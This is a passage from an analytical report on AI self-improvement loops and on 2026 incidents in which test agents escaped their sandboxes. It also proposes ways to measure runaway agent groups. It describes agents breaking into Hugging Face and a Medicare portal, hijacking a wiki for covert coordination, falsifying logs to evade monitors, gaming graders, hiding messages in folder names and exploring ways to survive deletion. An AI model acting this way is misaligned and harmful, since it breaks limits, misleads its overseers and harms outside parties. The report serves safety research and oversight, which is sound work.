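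So the conclusion depends on inputs that nobody outside the companies can measure well. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The paper is better evidence about which conditions its conclusion requires than about whether those conditions hold.

#### Accelerations that stop

Even if the product passed 1, it might not stay above 1. Suppose two processes each account for half of the cost of training, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total cost by 45 per cent, and even making it free would cut the total by only half. Some programs are also close to a natural limit. A program that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts", probably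 first on tasks where checking an answer takes little work.

A lasting acceleration could also be mostly confined to narrow abilities. Agents might get steadily better at shortening training runs, which is all this loop needs, without getting much better at running a business or treating patients. Watching the wider economy would then be a poor way to detect the acceleration. It would also be a mistake to infer broad progress from a company's scores on optimisation tasks, which could rise sharply while its models became only slightly more useful.

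### Does computing power hold the loop back?

Some people think a shortage of chips would limit how much automated researchers could speed up AI development. They can point to an Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. If every idea needs a large experiment, a company that adds a thousand automated researchers but no chips will mostly have more experiments waiting to run.

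OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in August provide a small natural experiment. In the week after the company moved the model into more secure research environments, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training runs and experiments fell by 59.2 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, as expected when chips are scarce. But the reallocation does not show that the other work was as valuable, and it may have been much less so.

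A further argument is that better algorithms may not pay off without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, estimated that progress in the first phase of training was about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case:

capability = the smaller of efficiency and training computing power × training computing power

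Suppose capability equals computing power times efficiency, but the company can't use efficiency gains above 10 without more chips. If computing power is 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising efficiency to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until the company gets more chips. Agents could therefore make major discoveries that no one could use.

The main reply is that companies may have found methods suited to large runs because they were doing large runs. Academic laboratories with few chips already look for methods that work at small scale. Agents that had to improve themselves with a fixed supply of chips might do the same, and the loop would then depend less on growth in computing power than past progress suggests.

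Agents can also find more efficient ways to run a model, which lets a company run more agents on the same machines. Some of those agents can then look for further efficiency gains. This second loop adds to the first, so together they could pass the threshold even if neither does alone.

Some evidence suggests that agents are still weak at helping to build their successors. METR had six models try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. According to The Decoder, the models started from a record set in March 2026, when people had already made training 33 times faster, and each could spend up to $10,000. Human work on the project costs roughly $2,500 for each further 1 per cent of speed, though METR calls that figure very uncertain. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand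 dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) likens such agents to a robot that helps with an apple harvest by picking the fruit it can reach.

This result counts against the idea that a company can buy unlimited progress by running more agents, but it also suggests that the agents ran short of good ideas before they ran short of computing power, so more chips would not have helped. A better model might help, since it could find improvements that these agents could not.

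The supply of chips is not fixed either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. More capable models also bring in money to buy more chips. This wider loop depends on factories, power stations and investors, so it is slower than one that involves only software. It can also meet political resistance. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

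The central unknown is how well extra research labour can substitute for extra chips. Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors on the paper, tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive. A company could find out more directly by giving randomly chosen teams additional agents, additional chips or both. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest first asking research managers how much more progress they would make in each case. If doubling the researchers would increase progress by 10 per cent and doubling the chips would increase it by 60 per cent, computing power is the tighter limit. If the figures were reversed, automated researchers could speed up the loop considerably before chips became the limit.

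Forecasters have had to judge without such data. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that growth in effective computing power (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that a system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are compatible, because a system that can build its successor might not do so any faster than people do now. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend that OpenAI announced its research intern.

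## Trial runs that reached outside systems, and how long people took to notice

A company can halt a test or training run at any time, but someone first has to notice a reason to. During 2026, agents in several supposedly limited trials reached unrelated websites and servers. Some of the people affected noticed within days. The companies running the agents sometimes took weeks to notice, and the public often didn't find out for about three months.

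Agents can reach outside systems even when a run is only meant as a test. OpenAI meant its ExploitGym agents to have no internet access, but they got out through a shared service. Another group of OpenAI's agents was allowed to read the web for ordinary research tasks and found a way to write to it as well. At Anthropic, misconfigured evaluations let agents reach real organisations. In each case, staff thought they were doing what this report calls a dry run.

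### The dates

The dates for OpenAI's own systems come mainly from the company's technical report, and those for the German site come mostly from Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

| Trial | Start | First notice | Who noticed | What ended it | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first internal message board | 12 May | About 26 May | An OpenAI team | Staff took the service offline on 5 July, after an outage | 5 August |
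| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | Many runs stopped on 12 July, cause unknown; Hugging Face cut access on 13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 19 July | A routine security monitor | Staff stopped the runs | By 5 August |
| German wiki | 24 May | 2 June | The site's moderator | Posts stopped on 22 June, probably because OpenAI stepped in | 4 September, by outside researchers |
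| At least 12 other websites | May or earlier | September | Outside researchers | Unclear | By 9 September |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | OpenAI learned of it | Unclear | Government told on 10 September |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | April | By 30 July | Anthropic reported it | Unclear | 30 July |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 | Unclear | By 4 August | The institute reported it | Unclear | 4 August |

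The last three cases have the fewest firm dates. OpenAI's agents entered a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, and the company told the government 84 days later. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions on live systems in 122 runs, so at most 16 per cent of the runs included one. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Agents in separate runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers these incidents less serious than the Hugging Face attack, but they show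 that the problem isn't confined to one company's models or test environment.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that agents had turned it into a message board. The researchers who discovered the activity, including Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, had been searching the internet in late August for signs of unauthorised agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident' after its agents were discovered* (2026), agents posted about 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names. They mostly exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions.

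The site's moderator noticed the agents on 2 June and began deleting pages that month, but the agents kept posting, with a surge on 16 June. Three days later, one agent warned the others about the deletions and named a backup page. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a few last edits at the start of July.

OpenAI probably caused the drop. Clark quotes the researchers as saying that the company found out and that activity plummeted a day later. Their evidence is circumstantial. Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI came to the site shortly before the posts stopped, but the record on the wiki would look much the same if the runs had been due to end that day.

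Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of the episode. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) reports the researchers' view that the company learned of it in June. Seetharaman and Satter's sources say that OpenAI officials learned of it "weeks" before the September report. Both could be true if staff dealt with the agents in June and senior officials heard about it later. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), OpenAI did not say in its public statement when it had found out.

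The date matters because OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the company knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack. If so, people at OpenAI had by then seen agents communicating without permission on two unrelated channels, one inside the company and one on the public web, and had reason to expect the agents to find a third. The wiki also makes it harder to blame the behaviour on hacking tests, since these agents were only supposed to look things up.

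Publication quickly led to more discoveries. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding one site after another. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they had found at least 12 by 9 September. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, and had exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents had also used other people's exposed access keys to get public crime figures from an FBI site, though the researchers stressed that no agent had broken into a private FBI database.

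Byrd told Nolan that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period the original report covered, so whatever happened on 22 June ended the posts on one site but may not have ended the behaviour.

### Delays compared with the agents' pace

The table below counts from the start of each episode. For Hugging Face, that is the moment agents first read data from its servers.

| Episode | Until anyone noticed | Until the company running the agents knew | Until disclosure |
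|---|---|---|---|
| First internal message board | 14 days | 14 days | 85 days |
| Hugging Face | About 2 days at most | 9 days | 5 days |
| German wiki | 9 days | Probably 28 days | 103 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 44–74 days | 44–74 days | 84 days, to the government |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Up to 3–4 months | Up to 3–4 months | 3–4 months |

In the Hugging Face and wiki cases, people at the affected sites noticed first, but they could not switch the agents off. Hugging Face could at least shut the agents out of its systems, while the wiki's moderator could only delete pages as agents made new ones.

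The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or 293 an hour. OpenAI's first alert that led to the discovery came eight days and seven hours after agents began reading Hugging Face's data. At that pace, they could have carried out about 58,000 actions before the alert. They did far less because Hugging Face had cut off their access on the third day and many of the runs had already stopped.

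Delays of a few hours can also be harmful. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitor raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of an underlying machine. At 16:48, one created an administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved the task it had been given.

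Dividing the response delay by the doubling time gives the number of doublings possible before anyone responds. The main message board in July at first doubled its membership about every half hour. At that rate, a response within an hour would have allowed two doublings. A response after 14 days, which is how long OpenAI staff took to notice the first board, would have allowed 672, so only the supply of agents would have limited the spread.

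### Warnings that led nowhere

OpenAI usually took longest to decide what a warning meant. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the first message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board. Staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the shared service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing two days later.

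Some people at OpenAI had already seen the first board twice when the company cleared it. According to OpenAI, the people in charge of incident response did not know of the board or see the significance of agents communicating, so Anderson's statement that OpenAI cleared it without detecting it is true only of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more accurately says that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Stopping the run on 27 June would have ended it two weeks before the break-in, but might only have postponed the trouble if staff had then restarted the tests unchanged.

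The response was weak partly because OpenAI had no obvious category for what it was seeing. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, largely as a research question. Findings went into research publications, whereas a security breach triggered an established response. Agents leaving notes for one another seemed to be a research matter until they broke into another company.

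Warnings can also go unread. In the Google DeepMind run, several agents filed bug reports and proposed repairs through a feedback channel that nobody was monitoring.

#### Too much to read

Investigators face a different problem, which is how much text there is to read. The main July board contained about 1.2 million entries, and Wijk and colleagues worked with more than 70,000 messages and files from it. Spending ten seconds on each of those messages and files would take one person 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, not counting the transcripts, which are much longer.

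GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of this reading for them, overlooked several falsified records, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the main board. Some of the attackers ran on the same model. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, because copies of one model may go wrong together. This should reduce shared blind spots, but it won't help if a record is missing or false.

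Some records were false because agents had tested their falsifying tools on them, and others were missing recent activity because technical resets had removed it. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The investigators found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, so both can be true only if the monitors read a different record. If they read the same transcripts, a monitor could report that an agent ran a harmless command when it had run something else.

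#### How the two investigations met

OpenAI connected its own problem to Hugging Face's partly by chance. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on an outside service. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. The two companies had been investigating the same intruder, and Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI.

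If either company had kept its findings to itself, the connection would probably have taken longer to make. This is the strongest practical argument for disclosure. The wiki case supports it, since volunteers found a dozen more sites within days of learning what to look for.

OpenAI says it kept quiet about the wiki because it considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already reported. The behaviour was similar, but the owners of small websites wouldn't have learned from earlier reports about unwanted internet use that agents might be filling their pages. Seetharaman and Satter's sources also say that attempts to widen the internal investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation.

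Nolan reports that no US law requires companies to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. If OpenAI knew on 21 June and the episode counted as serious, the 15-day deadline would have been 6 July, the day before ExploitGym resumed.

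Outside investigators can shorten these delays only if they get access. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months, which would be far too slow to stop an incident in progress but would help prevent the next one.

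### How the episodes ended

Only some of these episodes are known to have ended because of something people did. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI's staff stopped the runs on 19 July. Staff also closed the first internal message board, but by accident, while repairing a compromised service.

The wiki probably belongs with these, though the only evidence is timing. The mass stop on 12 July remains unexplained, though Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process. AISI's test runs presumably ended on schedule, but no one has shown that any of the larger episodes ended only because its runs expired. It is unclear how the activity stopped on the other websites and in the Medicare and Anthropic cases.

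The same events can also be read in a more reassuring way. Every episode whose course is known ended, and nobody had to fight the agents for control of the computers that ran their models. Routine monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, so the basic tools worked even when people misjudged the results. Hugging Face, with no warning from OpenAI, cut off hundreds of agents about two days after they first got in.

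Fully shutting down a model took longer than stopping a test. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July, staff reported that every workload using the research model's family had stopped, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, staff found one more version still running and shut it down. A company that loses track of a version cannot be sure it has stopped everything, even when it owns all the machines.

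OpenAI then paused part of its training in August to add safeguards, and Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI also tightened network access, moved risky code into stronger isolation and extended automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning to training and evaluation.

Its new target is to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something serious. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At the pace of the July attack, agents could carry out about 290 actions in that hour, but an hour is much shorter than the nearly 13 hours they took to spread across Hugging Face's clusters.

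OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is easy to claim now that the company knows what to search for. The new default for handling alerts matters more. On 27 June, people received an alert and let the run continue. The new default would have required them to pause the run unless they could rule out a real problem.

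Monitoring may get harder. The expanded monitors read a model's written reasoning, and Nolan reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found a substantial decline in how much that reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. OpenAI is building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident within five days. It also said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The disclosure came much faster than in the wiki or Medicare cases, though the agent had also done much less.

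## Measurements and tests that would tell a dry run from a runaway process

Staff who receive an alert about a group of agents need to know whether the group is growing, whether it depends on them and whether they can stop it. They can't learn any of this by counting messages. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts had written about a third of the comments in an early sample of the forum, nearly all on 5 February. A chart of comments would have shown what looked like rapid growth, but the surge would have ended the next day.

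### Measurements on a running group

#### R for a marked instruction

An operator measures the reproduction number R by first giving one agent a harmless instruction that no other agent would invent, such as ending every file name with a particular nonsense word. When another agent adopts the word, the operator checks the logs to see whose text it had read. R is the number of new adopters divided by the number of agents that had the chance to pass the word on.

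An agent that adopts the word just before the trial ends has no chance to pass it on, so including it would understate R. *Share-Borne AI Virus* therefore reports R separately for early and later adopters. Even among simulated agents with about 20 steps or more left to run, 43 per cent passed the text to nobody, and the top fifth accounted for 62 per cent of the spread.

When spread is this uneven, a test needs more than one starting agent. Suppose R is 2 and the number of agents each adopter reaches follows a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion of 0.5. This is the type of skewed curve that the paper fits. About 45 per cent of adopters then reach no other agents, and a chain that starts with one agent dies out 64 per cent of the time. Starting five separate chains cuts the chance that they all die out to 11 per cent.

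For groups that mix models, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* uses a matrix that records how many agents a carrier from one model family reaches in its own family and in each of the others. Suppose each agent from company A passes a habit to two agents from company B and none from A, while each B agent passes it to one A agent and no B agents. Testing either company's agents alone gives R = 0. In a mixed group, the number of new carriers doubles every two steps, so R is about 1.4.

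R may exceed 1 inside the trial during a dry run, but no adopters appear outside it. In a runaway process that spreads between agents, R stays above 1 as the instruction reaches agents not enrolled in the trial.

Published values of R need checking, because some formulas can't give a reassuring answer. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, estimated R at 1.26 to 3.53 for mentions of various software capabilities on Moltbook, using

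R = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

where f is the share of agents that had mentioned a capability by the end. They acknowledge that any mention at all puts R above 1. The highest value counts only agents that mentioned some capability. Dividing by all the agents lowers it to 1.39.

They also conclude that R would stay above 1 even if transmission fell by 70 per cent. Yet they say R falls in proportion to transmission, so a 70 per cent fall would reduce their middle value of 2.33 to 0.70. Their published results match a different calculation, which shrinks f and applies the formula again. That calculation can never give a value below 1, so it can't show whether people could suppress the spread.

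#### Gain ratio with a sound grader

To calculate the gain ratio m, the operator saves the group's shared files after each round and gives each saved version to fresh agents with the same weights and budget. These agents attempt tasks the group has never seen. The rise in score from one version to the next is that round's gain.

This takes many tasks. If agents pass about half of 400 tasks, the standard error is 2.5 points for one score and about 3.5 for the difference between two independent scores, so a true gain of 6 points could be measured as anything from about −1 to 13. Using the same tasks for every version reduces the noise, as long as the tasks never leak into the group's files.

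The grader needs testing too. In Vaid's first experiment, only 78 per cent of the submissions that an automatic detector flagged as cheating were cheating. A revised detector was right more than 99 per cent of the time. Readers checked every flagged case and a random tenth of the rest without knowing which condition each submission came from, but these readers were also language models.

In a dry run, m can take any value, because a sealed group might improve quickly. In a runaway process driven by ability, m would stay at or above 1 for many rounds, including rounds after the agents had exhausted their original method.

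#### What the agents obtain for themselves

A group's self-supply is the share of its new resources that agents obtained without people providing them. The operator calculates it separately for new agents, using launch records; for computing power, using bills; and for access, using logs of passwords and permissions. If an agent uses a budget from a person to start another agent, the new agent counts as supplied by people, because the person can withdraw the budget.

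Suppose a group has 1,000 agents and 200 of them finish each day. People start 180 replacements, and agents start 20 on machines they have rented with their own earnings. Self-supply of new agents is therefore 10 per cent. If people stop, the group loses 180 agents on the first day. A dry run should show zero self-supply for all three resources. A runaway process has to replace at least as many agents as it loses, here 200 a day.

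METR (2026) already rates incidents for "overreach", which includes acquiring or using resources the agent was not meant to have. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR also concluded that models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", for example to acquire more computing power. This judgement about what agents could start does not measure how much they have obtained or show whether they could replace what they lost.

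#### Persistence after members are replaced

A habit is more durable if it survives when new agents take over from the ones that had it. The operator replaces every agent, lets the newcomers read the group's files, and compares them with fresh agents that have had no contact with the group:

persistence = (rate among newcomers − rate among outsiders) ÷ (original rate − rate among outsiders)

In Vaid's tests, the cheating rate was 70 per cent originally, 39 per cent among newcomers who had only the notes, and 32 per cent among outsiders. Persistence was therefore (39 − 32) ÷ (70 − 32), or about 18 per cent.

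The rate among outsiders also matters by itself. OpenAI's agents rebuilt message boards after staff had erased one, but training had put that habit into the weights, so outsiders running the same model might have built a board too. Persistence through the files could then be close to zero even though the habit was hard to remove.

Where an agent saves a self-copying text also affects how often it passes the text on. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with the text in the instruction file that loads at the start of each session passed it on in 55 per cent of later meetings. For agents that had saved it in another file, the figure was 17 per cent, mostly because they never brought it up. The text's meaning can also change as agents copy it. In one chain, a text about dependence on American technology became one about dependence on Linux machines. An operator should therefore check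 what the text now tells agents to do, as well as whether it is still there.

If operators clear the files and start new agents after a dry run, the habit becomes only as common as it is among outsiders, whereas in a runaway process it persists without help from people. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* notes that an agent can become susceptible again after a reset, so operators should also count repeat adoptions.

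#### How much people can read

The operator can estimate how much of the traffic people understand by drawing a random sample of logged messages and asking human readers to predict what each recipient will do. Multiplying the share they predict correctly by the share of all messages that the logs capture gives a rough estimate. If the logs capture 90 per cent of messages and readers predict correctly for 80 per cent of the sample, people understand roughly 72 per cent of the traffic.

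The Hugging Face attackers communicated through the names of folders in a software store. A message could be a long string of task names, abbreviations and capitals joined by underscores. Wijk and colleagues merged two categories of message, attempts to trick the grader and attempts to tamper with logs, because their AI classifier was especially unreliable at telling them apart. The records covered most of the board's activity, but nobody has estimated what share of it a person could understand.

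This measure should stay high in a dry run. A fall would make the group harder to steer but wouldn't show growth. A runaway process could also happen in plain English if nobody was reading.

#### Time to a complete stop

Shutdown time runs from the order to stop until no copy, scheduled task or stolen password remains active. To confirm this, the operator has to wait longer than the longest gap between scheduled tasks, because an agent that runs every four hours can look stopped for three hours.

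Dividing the stopping time by the doubling time gives the number of doublings possible before the shutdown finishes. As the group grows, this number stays small in a dry run, but in a runaway process it rises, or the shutdown never finishes because agents keep starting copies elsewhere.

### Experiments on the premises

Measuring a running group of agents can show that it is growing without showing why. Experiments can separate the causes. Each premise of the escalation argument implies a result that an experiment could contradict for a particular kind of agent and setting.

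Premise 3 is that linked agents achieve more than the same agents working alone. An operator can test this by randomly assigning identical agents to groups with or without a shared board and giving each group the same tasks and total budget. If the linked groups do no better, the premise is false in that setting. Comparing agents that joined a board with agents that stayed away would not be a fair test. Anderson points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that joined probably differed from the others beforehand.

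The operator can test premise 2, that useful revisions spread, by planting two marked instructions in similar wording, one that helps with the work and one that does nothing. If R for the useful one is below 1, the premise fails in that group. If both spread equally well, agents are copying instructions without selecting the useful ones, and the spread is no reason to expect improvement.

An agent should write the planted text. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied another agent's cheat in 48 of 84 cases, but the experimenters' version in only 11 of 84. A test with text written by people could therefore greatly underestimate R.

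The count also has to continue beyond the first recipients. Papadopoulos and colleagues let pairs of agents meet, wiped their conversations and had the new carriers meet fresh agents. Simulating every possible meeting would soon have been impractical, so they ran a fixed number at each step. If a share p of meetings passes the text on, it tends to spread when each carrier meets more than 1 ÷ p others, or more than four if p is 25 per cent. The researchers separately tested teams of six coding agents. Texts that spread when the first carrier could message everyone mostly failed to spread when they had to go through one intermediary.

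Closing the channel partway through a run shows whether exchange between agents is still driving a trend. The operator closes it at a random time in some groups and leaves it open in others. If a habit keeps spreading at the same rate in both, copying through the channel isn't the cause, and the growth is no evidence for premise 2. If performance keeps improving at the same rate in both, premise 3 fails for that stage of the work. Saved notes can delay the effect of the closure, so the groups have to keep running for some time afterwards. The operator must also watch other shared services, since agents may build a new channel there.

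Testing premise 4, that gains feed further gains, requires a freeze on human supplies. People stop adding agents, computing power, passwords, advice and new model versions, while the group continues with what it has. If m drops well below 1 after the freeze and stays there, the acceleration had been coming from what people supplied. A short freeze could miss this drop if the agents have a large unspent budget.

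Giving fresh agents only the notes tests whether the revisions themselves are useful. Premise 1 is only that agents can revise their instructions, which OpenClaw's templates already establish. If agents with the revised notes do no better than agents with the original instructions, the revisions have not stored any improvement for later agents to build on. The operator can also ask both sets of agents to make the next improvement. If the agents with the better notes make an improvement that is neither larger nor sooner, premise 4 fails for that round. "Darwin Gödel Machine" reports a similar comparison between its self-improving agent and a fixed improver.

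An unannounced stop tests premise 5, that people respond more slowly than the loop turns. Someone outside the team picks the day and plants a warning sign without telling the staff or the agents. The test separately records how long staff take to notice the sign and decide what to do, and how long the shutdown takes. If the total is repeatedly shorter than the agent group's doubling time, the premise is false for that group and that team.

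A security breach forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, which was something like an unannounced stop. The agents' login keys no longer worked when it returned, and Li reports that owners therefore had to reconnect their agents by hand. This is weak evidence that the agents could not restore their own access. The outage is little help in testing premise 5, because it closed the forum but left the agents running on their owners' machines.

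### Applying the measurements to four cases

In the table, "none known" means that no public figure has emerged. Companies and researchers may have unpublished ones.

| Measurement | Moltbook | DeepMind swarm | Hugging Face board | Company research loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R for a marked instruction | Never measured on the live site | None known; nobody separated copying from independent discovery | Never measured; one post could reach every reader | None known |
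| Gain ratio m | Never measured; no grader | None known; the grader accepted false proofs | Never measured; tools improved, but on no common scale | About 0.6, a very rough estimate |
| Self-supply | Never measured; owners reconnected agents after the outage | None known; researchers supplied the 100 agents | No self-started agents known; agents obtained much of their own access | None known; companies supply the chips and training runs |
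| Persistence | Never measured | None known; some agents saved the method, but the run ended | Never measured; new agents rebuilt boards and replaced lost coordinators | None known |
| Readable traffic | Never measured; posts were public | None known | Logs covered about 90% of activity; share understood never measured | None known |
| Time to a complete stop | Never measured | None known; the problems ran out | Not tested during the attack; shutting down the research model took about nine days | None known for a whole loop |

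Only the research loops have a value for m, and it depends on staff impressions of their own productivity. The Hugging Face board is the best-documented case, but it has no value for R, m or persistence because the investigators arrived after the attack was over and couldn't run these tests while the board was active. Investigators can learn from a log who posted what, but not what the same agents would have done without the board.

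### Readings that mislead

#### People behind the agents

Measuring self-supply and spread requires knowing which acts came from agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue in *Behind the Prompt* that nobody can tell this from a single post, since an owner could have privately told the agent to write exactly those words. As a partial exception, they say an agent probably acted alone if it responded to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction.

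Li, who is more optimistic, divided the standard deviation of the times between an account's posts by their average. An account that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent fell in the autonomous range and 54.8 per cent in the human-influenced range.

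Regular timing shows that an account follows a schedule, but a person may have written both the schedule and the posts. Li found no significant link between timing and either the content of the posts or the owner's profile, so the method relies on the outage for support. But the paper contradicts itself about which accounts returned first after the outage. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of accounts posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, as one would expect if people were reconnecting them, but also says that scheduled agents returned first because they needed no manual reconnection.

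Comparing the order of events with what chance would produce can be more informative than classifying accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues shuffled the times of mentions 1,000 times while keeping each agent in its own communities. Mentions of trading or automation tools followed one another in a pattern that chance would rarely produce. Mentions of risky techniques did not, so those agents may have raised the subject independently. The pattern for trading and automation tools could still have come from owners reacting to the same news.

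#### Selected screenshots

A genuine screenshot can still be unrepresentative. Li found that posts hostile to humanity made up only 0.43 per cent of Moltbook before the outage and 0.06 per cent afterwards, yet a newspaper could fill a page with them. Li also looked for the first posts behind six of the site's most famous stories, including the religion and the secret language. None came from an account with clearly regular timing, though two of the first posters could not be classified.

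The remedy is to choose a random sample of posts before reading any, and then check what happened after each one. A random sample of the output alone would not reveal the gap between social output and social substance on Moltbook, which *Agents in the Wild* (2026) calls the "illusion of sociality."

#### Agents that suspect a test

If agents think someone is watching, they may avoid behaviour they would otherwise try. They may also refuse a marked instruction because it looks like a trick, which would make the measured R too low.

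An agent's suspicions about how it is being evaluated can also increase the behaviour that people are trying to measure. OpenAI's agents knew that ExploitGym would score them and wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that grader worked. Without this false belief about the grader, many could have submitted the answers they already had. METR's incident ratings now count "unwanted metagaming" as a form of deception. The term broadly covers reasoning about how an evaluation works instead of doing the task.

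An operator can estimate how much agents change their behaviour when they suspect a test by running the same task with different cues. One version might mention a benchmark and a score, while another looks like ordinary work for a customer. If behaviour changes, the operator shouldn't apply the result from the obvious test to normal use. If it doesn't change, the agents may still have recognised both versions as tests, so it is worth checking their written reasoning for guesses about the grader.

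#### Unreliable records

Falsified passages like those in the Hugging Face transcripts would barely change a count of messages, but one of them could hide a critical command. An operator can check the transcripts against network logs and bills that agents cannot edit. The operator can also plant 50 known events and see how many the monitors find. If they find 40, an apparently complete record may be missing a fifth of similar events.

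#### Simulations with scripted shocks

Emergence World 2, from the start-up Emergence AI, appears to offer the long trial that most research lacks. In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, Barkley (2026) reports that researchers ran seven identical simulated worlds, each with different agents, for 16 days and introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. In *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, Angelo (2026) gives the number of simulations as eight.

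The researchers said the agents accepted false information without checking it, voted to "kill" another agent and tried to hide their activities. The agents also developed a language that observers found hard to understand. When the agents believed people might shut the experiment down, they explored ways to survive deletion.

These are reasons to run further tests, but the reported results don't provide any of the six measurements. The researchers chose the shocks, so the frequency of bad behaviour depends on their script as well as on the agents. To separate the two, they would need to run identical worlds without the shocks, and to run each model several times, since a difference between two worlds could be due to chance. An agent in an obvious simulation may plan its survival because that seems to fit the story, so the number of agents that do this matters less than whether any gain access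 they were not given.

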